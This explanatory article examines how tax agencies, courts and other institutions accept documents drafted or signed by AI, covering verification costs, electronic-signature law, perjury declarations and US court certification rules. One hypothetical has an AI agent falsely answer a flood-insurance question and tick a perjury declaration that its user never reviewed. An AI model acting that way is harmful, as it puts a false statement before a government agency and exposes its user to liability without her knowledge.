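# How institutions decide to accept documents prepared or attested by AI

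## What does it mean for an institution to accept a document?

Courts, tax agencies, audit regulators and insurers do much of their work on documents that other people send them, such as complaints, tax returns, audit reports and claims, and they have to decide whether to act on each one. An institution accepts a document when it takes the document in and gives it its intended effect, as when a court opens a case or a tax agency pays a refund. Accepting a document in this sense does not mean finding that it is true.

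Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used generative AI systems, which write text on request, to draft more and more of these documents. Sometimes a machine's output is the only support for what a document says. Institutions have responded with acceptance rules, which set conditions that the document, its signer or the tool behind it must meet before the institution will act. Institutions already checked far fewer of the documents people wrote than an outsider might suppose, and knowing this helps in understanding what such rules can do.

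### From arrival to a finding of truth

When people say an institution "accepted" a document, they may mean that it received the document, accepted it in a narrower sense, relied on it, or found it true.

Electronic tax filing separates the first two. When a return arrives, the IRS (Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax agency) immediately notifies the sender that it has received the transmission. Its system then checks the return against numbered validation rules and, within 24 hours, issues an acknowledgement marked either accepted or rejected. A rejection identifies the rule that the return broke and, where possible, the entry that broke it. A well-formed return with a false income figure can pass these checks and be accepted.

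Relying on a document means acting on its content. The British tax authority, HMRC, calls its practice "process now-check later". According to *SALF403*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, when HMRC works out the tax itself, it assumes the figures on the return are correct and makes almost no checks at that point. Under the same practice, staff normally pay a repayment first and keep the right to verify it afterwards, though they may verify first where they see particular risk, according to HMRC's *EM1609*.

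HMRC checks whether a tax return is true only if it opens an enquiry, the British term for a tax audit, and most returns never face one. If a return arrives on time, HMRC has 12 months from delivery to open an enquiry. If it does not, the return normally becomes "final", and HMRC need not tell the taxpayer that it has accepted it. A final return can still be false, and HMRC's *Enquiries into Tax Returns* notes that officials can make a further assessment later if carelessness, intent or incomplete disclosure led to a loss of tax.

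### Who prepares, who signs, who attests

The IRS (2025) invented a taxpayer named Tara Black to test tax software. She earned $22,970 from one employer and $19,500 from another in 2025, and her return has the same main parts as a real person's. Each employer reports her wages and the tax withheld from them on a form called a W-2, and the IRS gets the same figures. Suppose Tara gives her two W-2s to an AI system. It adds up the wages, enters $42,470 on the first income line of Form 1040, the standard individual return, and fills in the rest.

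The AI system is the preparer because it produced the content. Tara is the signer because she adopts the return, and the IRS can hold her to it. Her signature also carries an attestation, a statement that something is true, made so that others may rely on it. She declares under penalties of perjury that she has examined the return and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is "true, correct, and complete". Her employers also attest to her wages on the W-2s, although they neither prepare nor sign her return.

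If Tara pays a firm to file for her, the roles are split among more parties. She can authorise the firm to enter a five-digit PIN as her signature, but the firm must hold her signed authorisation before it transmits anything. In the IRS's draft of that authorisation form for December 2026, she declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined a copy of the return and that it is true, correct and complete. That sentence omits the qualification about knowledge and belief that appears on Form 1040.

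After Tara files, the IRS validates and accepts the return. It pays a refund if the $2,713 her employers withheld plus any credits exceeds the tax she owes. Later it compares the return with the W-2s. If the AI system overlooked the second employer, the mismatch can show up then, and the IRS will write to Tara.

The signature on a US tax return identifies a person the tax agency can pursue, but it doesn't establish that the figures are right. Under the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, a name signed on a return is prima facie evidence that the named person signed it, which means it stands until someone rebuts it. The Code also requires a declaration under penalties of perjury.

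Tara could have caught the AI system's mistake by comparing the return with the W-2s. With some documents, the signer has no such records to check. Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), describes the prosecution of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, who said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had read coordinates from a satellite positioning device and typed them into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. She could swear to what she had read and typed, but she did not know whether the device and the map were right. She and her colleagues did also testify that they knew the area.

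Roth separates machines that carry a person's statement, or help a person run a test, from machines that are the source of a claim. When a machine is the source, a human witness may be a "mere scrivener" whose presence creates "a veneer of scrutiny". The same distinction applies to paperwork, and a signature does not show which kind a document is. A document is prepared by a machine and attested by a human if the signer can check its content against something other than the machine's output. If she can only copy that output, the document's truth depends on the machine.

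### Why most documents go unchecked

Checking a document costs money, and often only the filer knows the facts. The economist Robert Townsend built a theory of contracts on this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, only the owner of an asset knows what it turned out to be worth unless someone pays to verify it.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how a reader decides whether to ignore a research paper, trust it, or verify it at cost *c*, and the same arithmetic applies to other documents. Let ρ be the probability that the paper is correct, *V* the value of using a correct one and *D* the damage from using a wrong one. Ignoring the paper yields 0, trusting it yields ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D* on average, and verifying it yields ρ*V* − *c*. So verifying beats ignoring when ρ*V* exceeds *c*, and beats trusting when (1 −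 ρ)*D* exceeds *c*. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, the reader verifies papers that are between 20% and 90% likely to be correct, trusts those above that range and ignores those below it. If *c* rises to 0.5, the range narrows to between 50% and 75%. At two-thirds the range vanishes, and the reader trusts or ignores each paper based on its author's reputation alone.

Unlike Kuhle's readers, courts and tax agencies generally cannot ignore a properly filed document just because they don't know the sender, but they can punish people who file false ones. If an institution can identify the signer, penalise false statements and check a sample of documents, it can leave most of them unread and still give every filer a reason to be careful. HMRC describes its later checks as "a powerful deterrent". It can open one without any particular suspicion, and it picks some returns at random, though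 it selects most cases using information it already holds.

The IRS audits only a small sample of the returns it receives. Its *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued* reports 271.4 million returns and other forms for fiscal year 2025, and its *Compliance presence* reports 497,621 audits closed that year, or about one for every 545 filings. (The ratio is rough, since many of those audits concerned earlier years' returns.) The IRS says it "accepts most returns as filed". New audits of individuals also fell by about a fifth, from about 387,000 in fiscal year 2024 to 307,000 in 2025. These totals are sums of counts in Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site using government inspectors' data, although the site itself puts the drop at 30%.

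Random audits at that rate could not keep a purely selfish filer honest. Suppose a false entry saves $1,000, the chance of a check is one in a hundred, and a filer who is caught repays the $1,000 plus a penalty. Cheating pays on average unless the penalty exceeds $99,000, and no ordinary tax penalty is anywhere near 99 times the tax at stake. Much of compliance must therefore come from something other than random audits. Some comes from honesty and some from targeted audits. The IRS examined 6.6% of individual returns for 2021 that reported income of $10 million or more, against 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million. Much of the rest comes from cheap comparison with what third parties report. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS closed 987,460 cases under the programme that matches returns with forms such as the W-2, nearly twice the number of audits. Had Tara also earned $3,000 in cash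 that nobody reported, matching would have missed it.

### Five kinds of acceptance rule

Institutions that worry about AI have adapted these older procedures. Their rules fall into five kinds, which differ in what they require and when they take effect.

- Exclusion: the institution refuses machine-made content. Sookman (2026) cites a recent decision of a British Columbia tribunal whose rules bar parties from relying on AI-generated evidence or materials.
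- Disclosure of AI use: the filer must state that AI helped to prepare the document. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes a platform for research preprints that requires authors to disclose significant use of generated text.
- Certification of human review: a person must state, in a prescribed form, that he or she checked the content. Tara's declaration that she examined a return somebody else prepared is an example that owes nothing to AI.
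- Conditions on the tool: the software must meet a standard, whatever it goes on to produce. Test returns like Tara's serve this purpose, since a vendor can find faults in its product before a real taxpayer depends on it.
- Penalties after the fact: the institution takes the document and punishes the signer if it proves false. New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* recounts how a federal judge fined lawyers and their firm $5,000 over bogus judicial opinions.

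Exclusion and disclosure both depend on the institution learning that someone used AI, which filers can often hide. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* considers it unlikely that any editor or technology can keep distinguishing human from machine writing. Certification avoids the detection problem by making a person answerable for the document whatever tool they used, but it is only as reliable as the check behind it, and whether signers really check is disputed. Penalties depend on someone finding the error. In practice, institutions combine these approaches. The preprint platform, for example, also holds human authors responsible, refuses to list AI systems as authors and may restrict people who submit too much.

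### Cheap drafting and costly checking

Before generative AI, the effort of writing acted as a filter, though no rule required it. A long, orderly document took time to write, so its existence was some evidence that its author had done the work. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) calls the academic paper a "proof of work" in this sense and argues that AI has ended the correlation between good prose and good research.

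The best measurements come from hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online labour platform that gave some of its workers a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it. Before the launch, workers who tailored their letters to the job were more likely to hear from the employer. That correlation fell by 52% afterwards, while the correlation between employer contact and the platform's score for past work rose by 22%. Employers had started to rely less on the letter, though Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate an extreme case in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often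 and the least able fifth 14% more often.

A polished legal document can also present a weak case. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting contained markedly more citations than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson inferred AI use from the text, so the comparison does not show that AI made the complaints worse. It does suggest that the number of citations in a complaint is a poor guide to the strength of the case.

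A reviewer who doesn't change how they read can start to do harm when polished writing becomes easy to produce. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) derives this result for journals. A review process that gives moderate weight to good writing does little damage while good writing is hard to produce, but once polish takes almost no effort, the process rewards something every author can supply.

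If each author can produce *k* times as many documents and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to review each document falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. In Kuhle's model, this scarcity of attention raises the cost of checking, and the share of papers that anyone verifies falls towards zero as writing becomes free. Readers then believe established authors without checking their work and ignore unknown ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between producing and checking work to widen across the economy, because computing power keeps cutting the cost of production while human time limits checking.

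That forecast is less certain than the fall in drafting costs. Kuhle's result reverses if AI cuts the cost of checking faster than the cost of writing, and it plausibly will for some checks. Software can add up a column, search a database for a cited case or detect that Tara's return omits a W-2, and it can do so for every document that arrives. But it can't find her unreported cash by reading the return, so someone would have to pay for an investigation to uncover it.

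## Can a machine sign a document, or only prepare it?

In the tax example, an AI system filled in Tara Black's return and Tara signed it. An AI agent, a system that operates websites and programs for its user, can now do the signing too, by ticking a box, typing a name and pressing "submit". Whether this counts as her signature depends on the signature's legal purpose. US law has let software conclude contracts for more than 25 years, and treats the result as the act of whoever used the software. A statement made under penalty of perjury is harder to delegate, because perjury depends on what the person making the statement believed.

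### What a signature does

A signature identifies a person and shows that the person meant to adopt the text. It also exposes that person to a penalty or a lawsuit if the text proves false or the person breaks a promise made in it.

Whether something counts as a signature depends mainly on intent. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) is a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. It defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process, attached to or associated with a record, that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Under the official comments, a voice on an answering machine or a click on "I agree" can be a signature, but only if the person intends to sign. Some courts have treated the letterhead on a fax as a signature and others have not, depending on whether the sender meant it to authenticate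 the page. Likewise, using a cryptographic key signs a document only if the holder means to sign it, not just to log in.

In 2000, Congress passed E-SIGN, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter. Like UETA, it requires a "person" behind the signature, and both acts define that word to include companies and government agencies but not computer programs. An AI system therefore can't sign on its own behalf under either act. It can only carry out the signing for somebody else.

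A signer's risk depends on the document. A buyer who signs an order promises to pay, and the seller can sue her if she doesn't. A witness who signs a declaration claims that something is true, and the state can prosecute her if she lied. The buyer can sensibly promise in advance to pay for whatever her software orders, within limits, but the witness can't honestly vouch for a statement before she knows what it says.

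### Contracts that nobody reads

UETA's drafters had in mind a kind of trade already common in 1999. A carmaker's computer receives information that falls within preset limits and sends an order for parts. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own limits, confirms it and starts the shipment, without an employee on either side reading anything. UETA calls each computer an electronic agent, which it defines as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records independently, without review by an individual.

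Under UETA, a company can't escape such a contract by arguing that nobody intended to make it. Electronic agents can form a contract between them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. This departs less from ordinary contract law than it seems to, because courts generally judge agreement by its outward signs, and a company that switches on an ordering system has given its suppliers a fairly clear sign that it will stand by the orders.

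The company generally can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the computer placed the order. The comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. In one of the commissioners' examples, a computer sends a purchase order with its owner's name on it when inventory reaches a set level. The order and the signature are the owner's, just as if an authorized employee had typed the name.

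Under E-SIGN's narrower rule, a contract or other record does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to create or deliver it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law, usually state law, determines attribution. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces UETA's rule almost word for word. New York has its own electronic signature statute instead of UETA, but its definition of a signature conforms to the federal one, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer.

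Today's AI agents easily fit UETA's definition, but they fit less well with the reasoning in its comments, which is based on machines that act only within their preset programming. A carmaker that sets a reorder level knows what will trigger an order, but a traveller who asks an AI agent to book a pleasant hotel in Lisbon didn't write the program and can't predict which hotel it will pick or what cancellation terms it will accept. The drafters wrote that AI might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition accordingly. Courts will probably still hold the traveller to the booking, because she chose to delegate it and the hotel couldn't have known what she had in mind.

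A buyer has less protection against her AI agent's mistakes than against her own. Suppose she types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated site. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets her undo the order if the site gave her no chance to correct the error and she reports it promptly, follows the rules for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. That right covers only errors that an individual makes, so if her agent enters the 1,000, she normally has to rely on her contract and the general law of mistake.

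### The UNCITRAL rule on attribution

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Under this one, as under UETA, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, but the model law deals more directly with systems that a party uses but does not run. Earlier UNCITRAL texts were based on the assumption that one of the parties, or someone acting for it, programmed or operated the system. However, the user of an AI agent often depends on a company that built the system and controls most of how it works.

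Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Without one, the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the model law lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known what the system was doing at each step, and an unexpected result alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

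Attribution in this sense only links the output to a person rather than to the machine, and other law determines what that person owes. An optional article covers outputs that the person did not expect. If a dealer's AI agent offers a $20,000 car for $20, the offer is still the dealer's. But the buyer can't rely on it if the dealer could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the dealer did not expect it.

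UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for deciding what the user of an automated system intended or knew. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The drafters omitted the rule, partly because existing legal requirements on state of mind vary so much, and left the question to judges. This gap matters far more for a declaration than for an ordinary purchase, because the signer's belief can decide whether she committed a crime. However, the model law covers only contracts and would not apply to most declarations anyway.

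No state appears to have enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's status table of 1 September 2026 has no column for it, and the six enactments in UNCITRAL's highlights for 2025 all concern older model laws. Adoption may come indirectly, through a model law on digital trade that the Commonwealth has drafted. That law is meant to help Commonwealth members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw.

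### Signatures and seals in the European Union

In the United States, a company can sign a document. Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and signatures, only a natural person (a human being) can sign. A company or other legal person instead creates an electronic seal, which is data attached to a document to ensure its origin and integrity.

Signatures and seals have different legal effects. Those that meet the regulation's strictest technical standards are called "qualified". A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the named organisation and that nobody has altered it since.

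A company could have a server seal thousands of invoices overnight without misleading anyone, since a seal does not imply that a person read them. The US Government Publishing Office does something similar with its electronic copies of federal statutes, though Americans would call it a digital signature. The office's copy of E-SIGN carries an attestation, in the name of the Superintendent of Documents, that the file has not been altered since the office released it. The attestation does not imply that the Superintendent agrees with the statute.

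An AI system is neither a natural nor a legal person, so under the regulation it can neither sign nor seal for itself. An organisation could let an AI agent apply its seal, but the seal would be the organisation's and would not satisfy a rule that requires an individual's signature. Under the regulation's preamble, however, where a transaction requires a company's qualified seal, the qualified signature of its authorised representative should be equally acceptable.

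### An agent ticks the perjury box

Many US laws require a person to swear to a statement. Section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury*, usually lets the person sign a written declaration instead, without an oath or a notary. The declaration must be in the writing of the person making it, who must sign it as true under penalty of perjury, date it, and follow the statute's wording in substance.

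The 1976 act that created this option also rewrote the federal crime of perjury to cover it. A declarant commits perjury by willfully signing as true a material statement that he or she does not believe. Prosecutors can charge perjury even where no law required the statement to be under oath, according to *Perjury Cases*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual. The page calls the case law on these declarations "extremely limited". No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent can make one for its user.

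Suppose a flood damages Tara's house, and she tells an AI agent to apply for federal relief money. The form asks whether she has flood insurance. She does, but the agent answers no. It ticks "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", enters her name and the date, and submits the form without Tara ever opening it.

The agent has not declared anything in the legal sense, because it is not a person and no court can fine or imprison it. If anyone has made the declaration, it is Tara, but the electronic signature statutes do not settle whether she has. E-SIGN covers business, consumer and commercial affairs, so an application for federal aid may well fall outside it. UETA covers governmental affairs, but it is state law. Where these statutes apply, they allow electronic records in place of paper without changing what the people involved must do. In an example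 from the commissioners, a court clerk administers an oath in person to a buyer who is swearing to an affidavit about defective goods, and then both sign electronically.

Whether prior authorisation is enough depends on what Tara authorised. If she reads the finished form and then tells the agent to tick the box, the agent does little more than carry out her decision, and a court would have good reason to treat the tick as hers. The IRS already accepts something close to this when a taxpayer examines her return and authorises a firm to enter her PIN. The US Patent and Trademark Office is stricter. It requires people who sign with a typed signature to insert it themselves, so an assistant can't do it even with permission.

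In the example, though, Tara gave her authority before the form had any answers in it. Arguably the tick is still hers, just as an employer is responsible for a name that an authorised employee types on an order. That probably makes the application hers, and the agency could refuse it or demand its money back. The argument is weaker for the declaration, because section 1746 calls for the person's own statement that the contents are true, and Tara had no view about an answer she had never seen. Her instruction to sign whatever the agency needs shows that she was willing to be bound, but it can't show that she believed the answer about insurance. The statute's wording seems to favour the view that she applied for the money without validly declaring anything.

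Even if a court accepted the tick as her declaration, a prosecutor would struggle to prove perjury. Tara did not know that the form said she had no insurance, so she did not willfully declare something she did not believe. Her position would be worse if she had suspected that the agent would lie and deliberately not checked, because US criminal law can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. Civil liability is easier to establish. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover triple damages from people who knowingly submit false claims for its money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, which might cover sending off a form unread.

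Tara is therefore safer from a perjury charge because she didn't read the form. The agency can't tell from a ticked box whether she read it. It could ask her to confirm the important answers on a separate screen, as UETA's comments suggest sellers do to catch buyers' errors. E-SIGN does not prevent agencies from setting standards and formats for filings. But an agent that has Tara's password can also click through a confirmation screen. The agency would need a step that only Tara can complete, such as a face or fingerprint check on her phone, and even that would show only that she was present when the form was submitted.

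## What must the filer of an AI-drafted court document certify?

Tara Black may avoid a perjury charge if she did not read a form, but a lawyer who files an unread brief has no such protection. In civil cases in the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document already vouches for the research behind it, whoever or whatever drafted it. Many judges have nonetheless added conditions for AI-drafted documents since 2023. Some require the name of the program, and some require a promise that a person checked the citations. Other judges have decided that the signature is enough.

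### What the signature already certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every complaint, motion and other paper. Whoever presents the paper certifies, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that she is not filing it for an improper purpose such as delay, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing it.

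Rule 11 normally requires no oath, but sincere belief alone does not satisfy it. A lawyer who thought a non-existent case was real can still violate the rule if a quick search would have exposed the mistake. A federal judge applied the rule in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), imposing a $5,000 fine after two New York lawyers cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Rule 11 does not mention citations, which leaves a small gap. AI systems produce hallucinated citations, which are references to sources that do not exist or do not say what the writer claims. A lawyer who cites an invented case for a point that is good law could argue that existing law supported her. The judge in *Mata* reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law. Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma reads the duty more broadly. In the court's *Candor, Accuracy, and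 Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), a set of guidelines for cases before him, he lists the existence and accurate description of cited authorities among the things a filer certifies under Rule 11.

### Naming the tool and marking the text

In June 2026, Judge Ernest Gonzalez of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, who sits in Del Rio, issued the *Standing Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A standing order sets conditions for every case before a judge, and this one binds only people who appear before Gonzalez. He noted that a French researcher had counted at least 1,148 US cases involving AI hallucinations, and he began requiring in civil cases a certificate that he already required in criminal ones.

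In the three-sentence sample certificate, the filer names the AI program and certifies that she has "independently verified" the document's legal and factual assertions. She also certifies that using the program did not disclose confidential or privileged information to anyone unauthorised. This confidentiality certification goes beyond Rule 11, which covers the content of a filing but not what a lawyer typed into a chatbot while writing it.

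Gonzalez requires a certificate only from people who used generative AI, so a missing certificate could mean either that the lawyer did not use it or that she ignored the order. Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado removed this ambiguity in her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), which requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If they used AI, they must certify that a person reviewed the generated language for accuracy, even if someone edited it afterwards, and that the citations refer to real authorities. Wang's sample wording, which is only an illustration, also names ChatGPT and records the client's consent. She may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party can file it again.

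Other judges want to know which parts of a filing AI generated. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of Philadelphia requires filers to identify "precisely what portion or portions" contain generated content, which tool they used, and how they used it. A milder district-wide rule in the Northern District of Texas requires filers to disclose on the first page of a brief that it was prepared with generative AI, and to identify the generated parts only if the judge asks.

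Some state judges in Colorado require lawyers to identify AI-generated content by page and line, which is difficult when a lawyer has reworked an AI draft. In *Rule 11 Is enough*, Baskerville, a trial lawyer there, describes having an AI system produce a first draft, then cutting, rewriting and reorganising it and adding his own research. He does not know which lines of the result he should mark, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A lawyer could comply by marking the entire brief, but then the judge would learn no more than from a notice on the first page.

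A few courts exclude AI-drafted filings. Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed US orders for the Drug and Device Law blog in April 2026, found that the Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI for research, apart from AI built into traditional legal research tools. In Ohio, Judge Newman bans the use of AI to prepare any filing but exempts legal and internet search engines and Microsoft's office software. Search engines and office software now include generative AI, so it is unclear how much the ban still covers.

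### Certifying that a person checked

In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515, on its own motion, so that the signer of any document filed in the state's courts represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The representation is the same whether an AI system, a junior lawyer or the signer found the cases, so nobody has to decide whether a tool such as a spelling checker counts as AI. Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the possible sanctions.

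The Florida Supreme Court acted because local judges had issued so many different orders. It called those orders reasonable but said they had "created a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations", according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026). The new rule took effect on 15 June and also covers people who represent themselves.

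Connecticut's state judges followed on 23 June with a rule that lawyers and unrepresented filers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, or risk sanctions that can end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The same article reports that the judges amended the rule on signing documents so that a signature also certifies compliance with the AI rule, rather than creating a separate certificate. Local lawyers had seen the proposal as a natural extension of their existing duties, according to DeRosa (2026), in *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys*.

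On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, became the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt a certification rule for filings prepared with AI. From 1 January 2027, lawyers and unrepresented parties must certify that a human verified all the authorities and quotations in such a filing, according to Henderson (2026), *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. The person checking must also confirm that the cited decisions support the arguments, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ that draws on Reuters.

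These rules differ in how much checking they require. Suppose an AI-drafted brief cites one case that does not exist and a real case that was decided the opposite way from what the brief claims. Both citations break the Tenth Circuit's rule. The first also plainly breaks Florida's rule, but whether the second does is arguable, because a lawyer could say she "accurately cited" the case by giving its correct name, volume and page. A database search can find the first error in a few seconds, but someone has to read and understand the case to find the second.

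Judges also differ on how filers should show that they verified the AI's output. Most accept a bare assertion. Yeary notes that Judge Cronan in New York wants filers to describe in detail the steps they took. A description takes longer to write, but it is harder to sign without thinking, and an opponent can test it.

### Leaving it to the signature

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New Orleans, considered an AI rule before the Tenth Circuit did. In late 2023 it proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the result. Lawyers objected that existing rules were sufficient, and the court dropped the idea in 2024. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that several legal scholars hoped other courts would follow, and that a judge named Fuentes withdrew his own AI order because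 he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

Lawyers in Texas, which lies within the Fifth Circuit, still face special rules despite the decision. The Northern District's first-page notice appears in local rules dated September 2024. In the Southern District, Judge Olvera makes parties certify at the start of a case that they will either not use generative AI for drafting or have a person check its language against print reporters or traditional databases. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes an order in which the chief judge of the same district only reminded filers of their existing duties. Gonzalez wants filers to name the program. A Texas lawyer therefore has to check the judge's requirements to know what to attach.

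Robertson's Oklahoma guidelines of January 2026 are the clearest statement of the view that the filer's signature is enough. He does not "regulate, restrict, or require disclosure of" the tools used to prepare filings, but he holds that a reasonable inquiry requires a person to verify cited authority and that relying on automated output alone is insufficient. Disclosing the use of these tools does not excuse errors or reduce sanctions.

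Robertson seems to have reached this position after first requiring disclosure. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma in October 2025, he found that AI-drafted filings had violated both Rule 11 and his earlier guidelines, whose title referred to "Disclosure and Certification". Less than three months later, his new guidelines required no disclosure. They do not explain the change, but he could have found a violation in *Mattox* under Rule 11 alone.

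### Can a judge compel disclosure?

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* argued that courts cannot make people reveal their use of AI. He said Wang's standing order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and denied him due process and equal protection. He also said it encroached on his work product, the legally protected material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, and amounted to legislating from the bench.

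In April 2026, Wang herself rejected all the objections together as "without merit". She gave no further reasons, to judge by the passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026). The blog post defends the result more fully. Courts already make lawyers certify word counts, list the people they have served with a document and disclose who funded certain briefs, and these requirements do not generally face First Amendment scrutiny. A lawyer's freedom of speech in court is also very limited.

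The comparison with word counts is persuasive on free speech, since a statement that someone used ChatGPT expresses no opinion. It answers the work-product objection less well, because a word count reveals nothing about how a lawyer prepared the case. *Morgan v. V2X*, which a magistrate judge in the same court decided a few weeks earlier, is more helpful on that objection. The judge held that work-product protection covers an unrepresented litigant's use of AI to prepare for litigation but not the identity of the tool, as Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) explains.

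On that reasoning, a judge can probably require the program's name, as Gonzalez does. Requiring filers to mark AI-generated passages is more intrusive. Baskerville gives the example of a client who sends him an analysis written with the client's own AI system. If he uses part of it in a brief and must mark those lines as AI-generated, his opponent may learn which arguments came from a confidential exchange. *Hessert* does not settle this point, because Wang's order does not require marking and one district judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

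### Are the existing duties enough?

Supporters of special rules mostly agree that the duties already exist, but complain that people ignore them. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already verify their filings but that the court keeps seeing unverified AI-generated material, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Eastern District of Texas gave a similar reason for amending its own rule, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

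A certificate that every cited case exists could help because it is more specific than "reasonable inquiry". A lawyer may persuade herself that her inquiry was reasonable, but she knows whether she looked up the cases. If she signs without checking, a judge can punish a false statement without having to decide how much research was reasonable. Yeary points out that the other side can also use certificates to probe a filing and support a request for sanctions.

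The Tenth Circuit could punish misuse of AI even before the new rule. In December 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit (2025) ruled against the appellant, Moore, and, as an alternative ground, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. In February 2026 it criticised a filing with seven citations that the judges could not find. Judge Hartz wrote that there was "nothing inherently problematic" about using generative AI in legal practice but objected to its careless use, Colorado Politics (2026) reports. The new rule gives clearer notice of the existing duty to check and lets the court impose two more sanctions, treating the affected issue as waived or striking the document.

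Baskerville compares the AI system to a junior lawyer. No court asks a partner which sentences an associate wrote, because the partner who signs is responsible for all of them. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but a partner can question an associate about where a case came from, and an associate who invented six cases would probably lose her job. An AI system doesn't face that risk, so the partner has more reason to check its citations than an associate's. That supports a duty to check but gives the judge little reason to ask which sentences the AI system wrote.

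Disclosure could still help a court decide which filings to examine, but it becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI. If one brief in twenty carries a notice, a clerk can check the citations in that one first, but if nineteen in twenty do, the notice no longer narrows the search. The most careless filers may also leave the notice out. Honest lawyers bear the burden of complying and perhaps some stigma, and Baskerville fears that some will avoid AI and charge their clients more for the same work.

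The objections are therefore strongest against requiring filers to mark AI-drafted passages, which takes the most work and may reveal strategy. A short promise that the citations are real draws the weakest objections, because a lawyer who has already checked them can make it in a few seconds. Florida's version also avoids the need to define AI. The courts adopted their rules without evidence that such promises make people check their filings.

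### England: argument and evidence

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, approached the problem by type of document. Its interim report of 17 February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, covers documents prepared by lawyers and reports by expert witnesses. The proposals are not yet rules. In December 2026, the project's web page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

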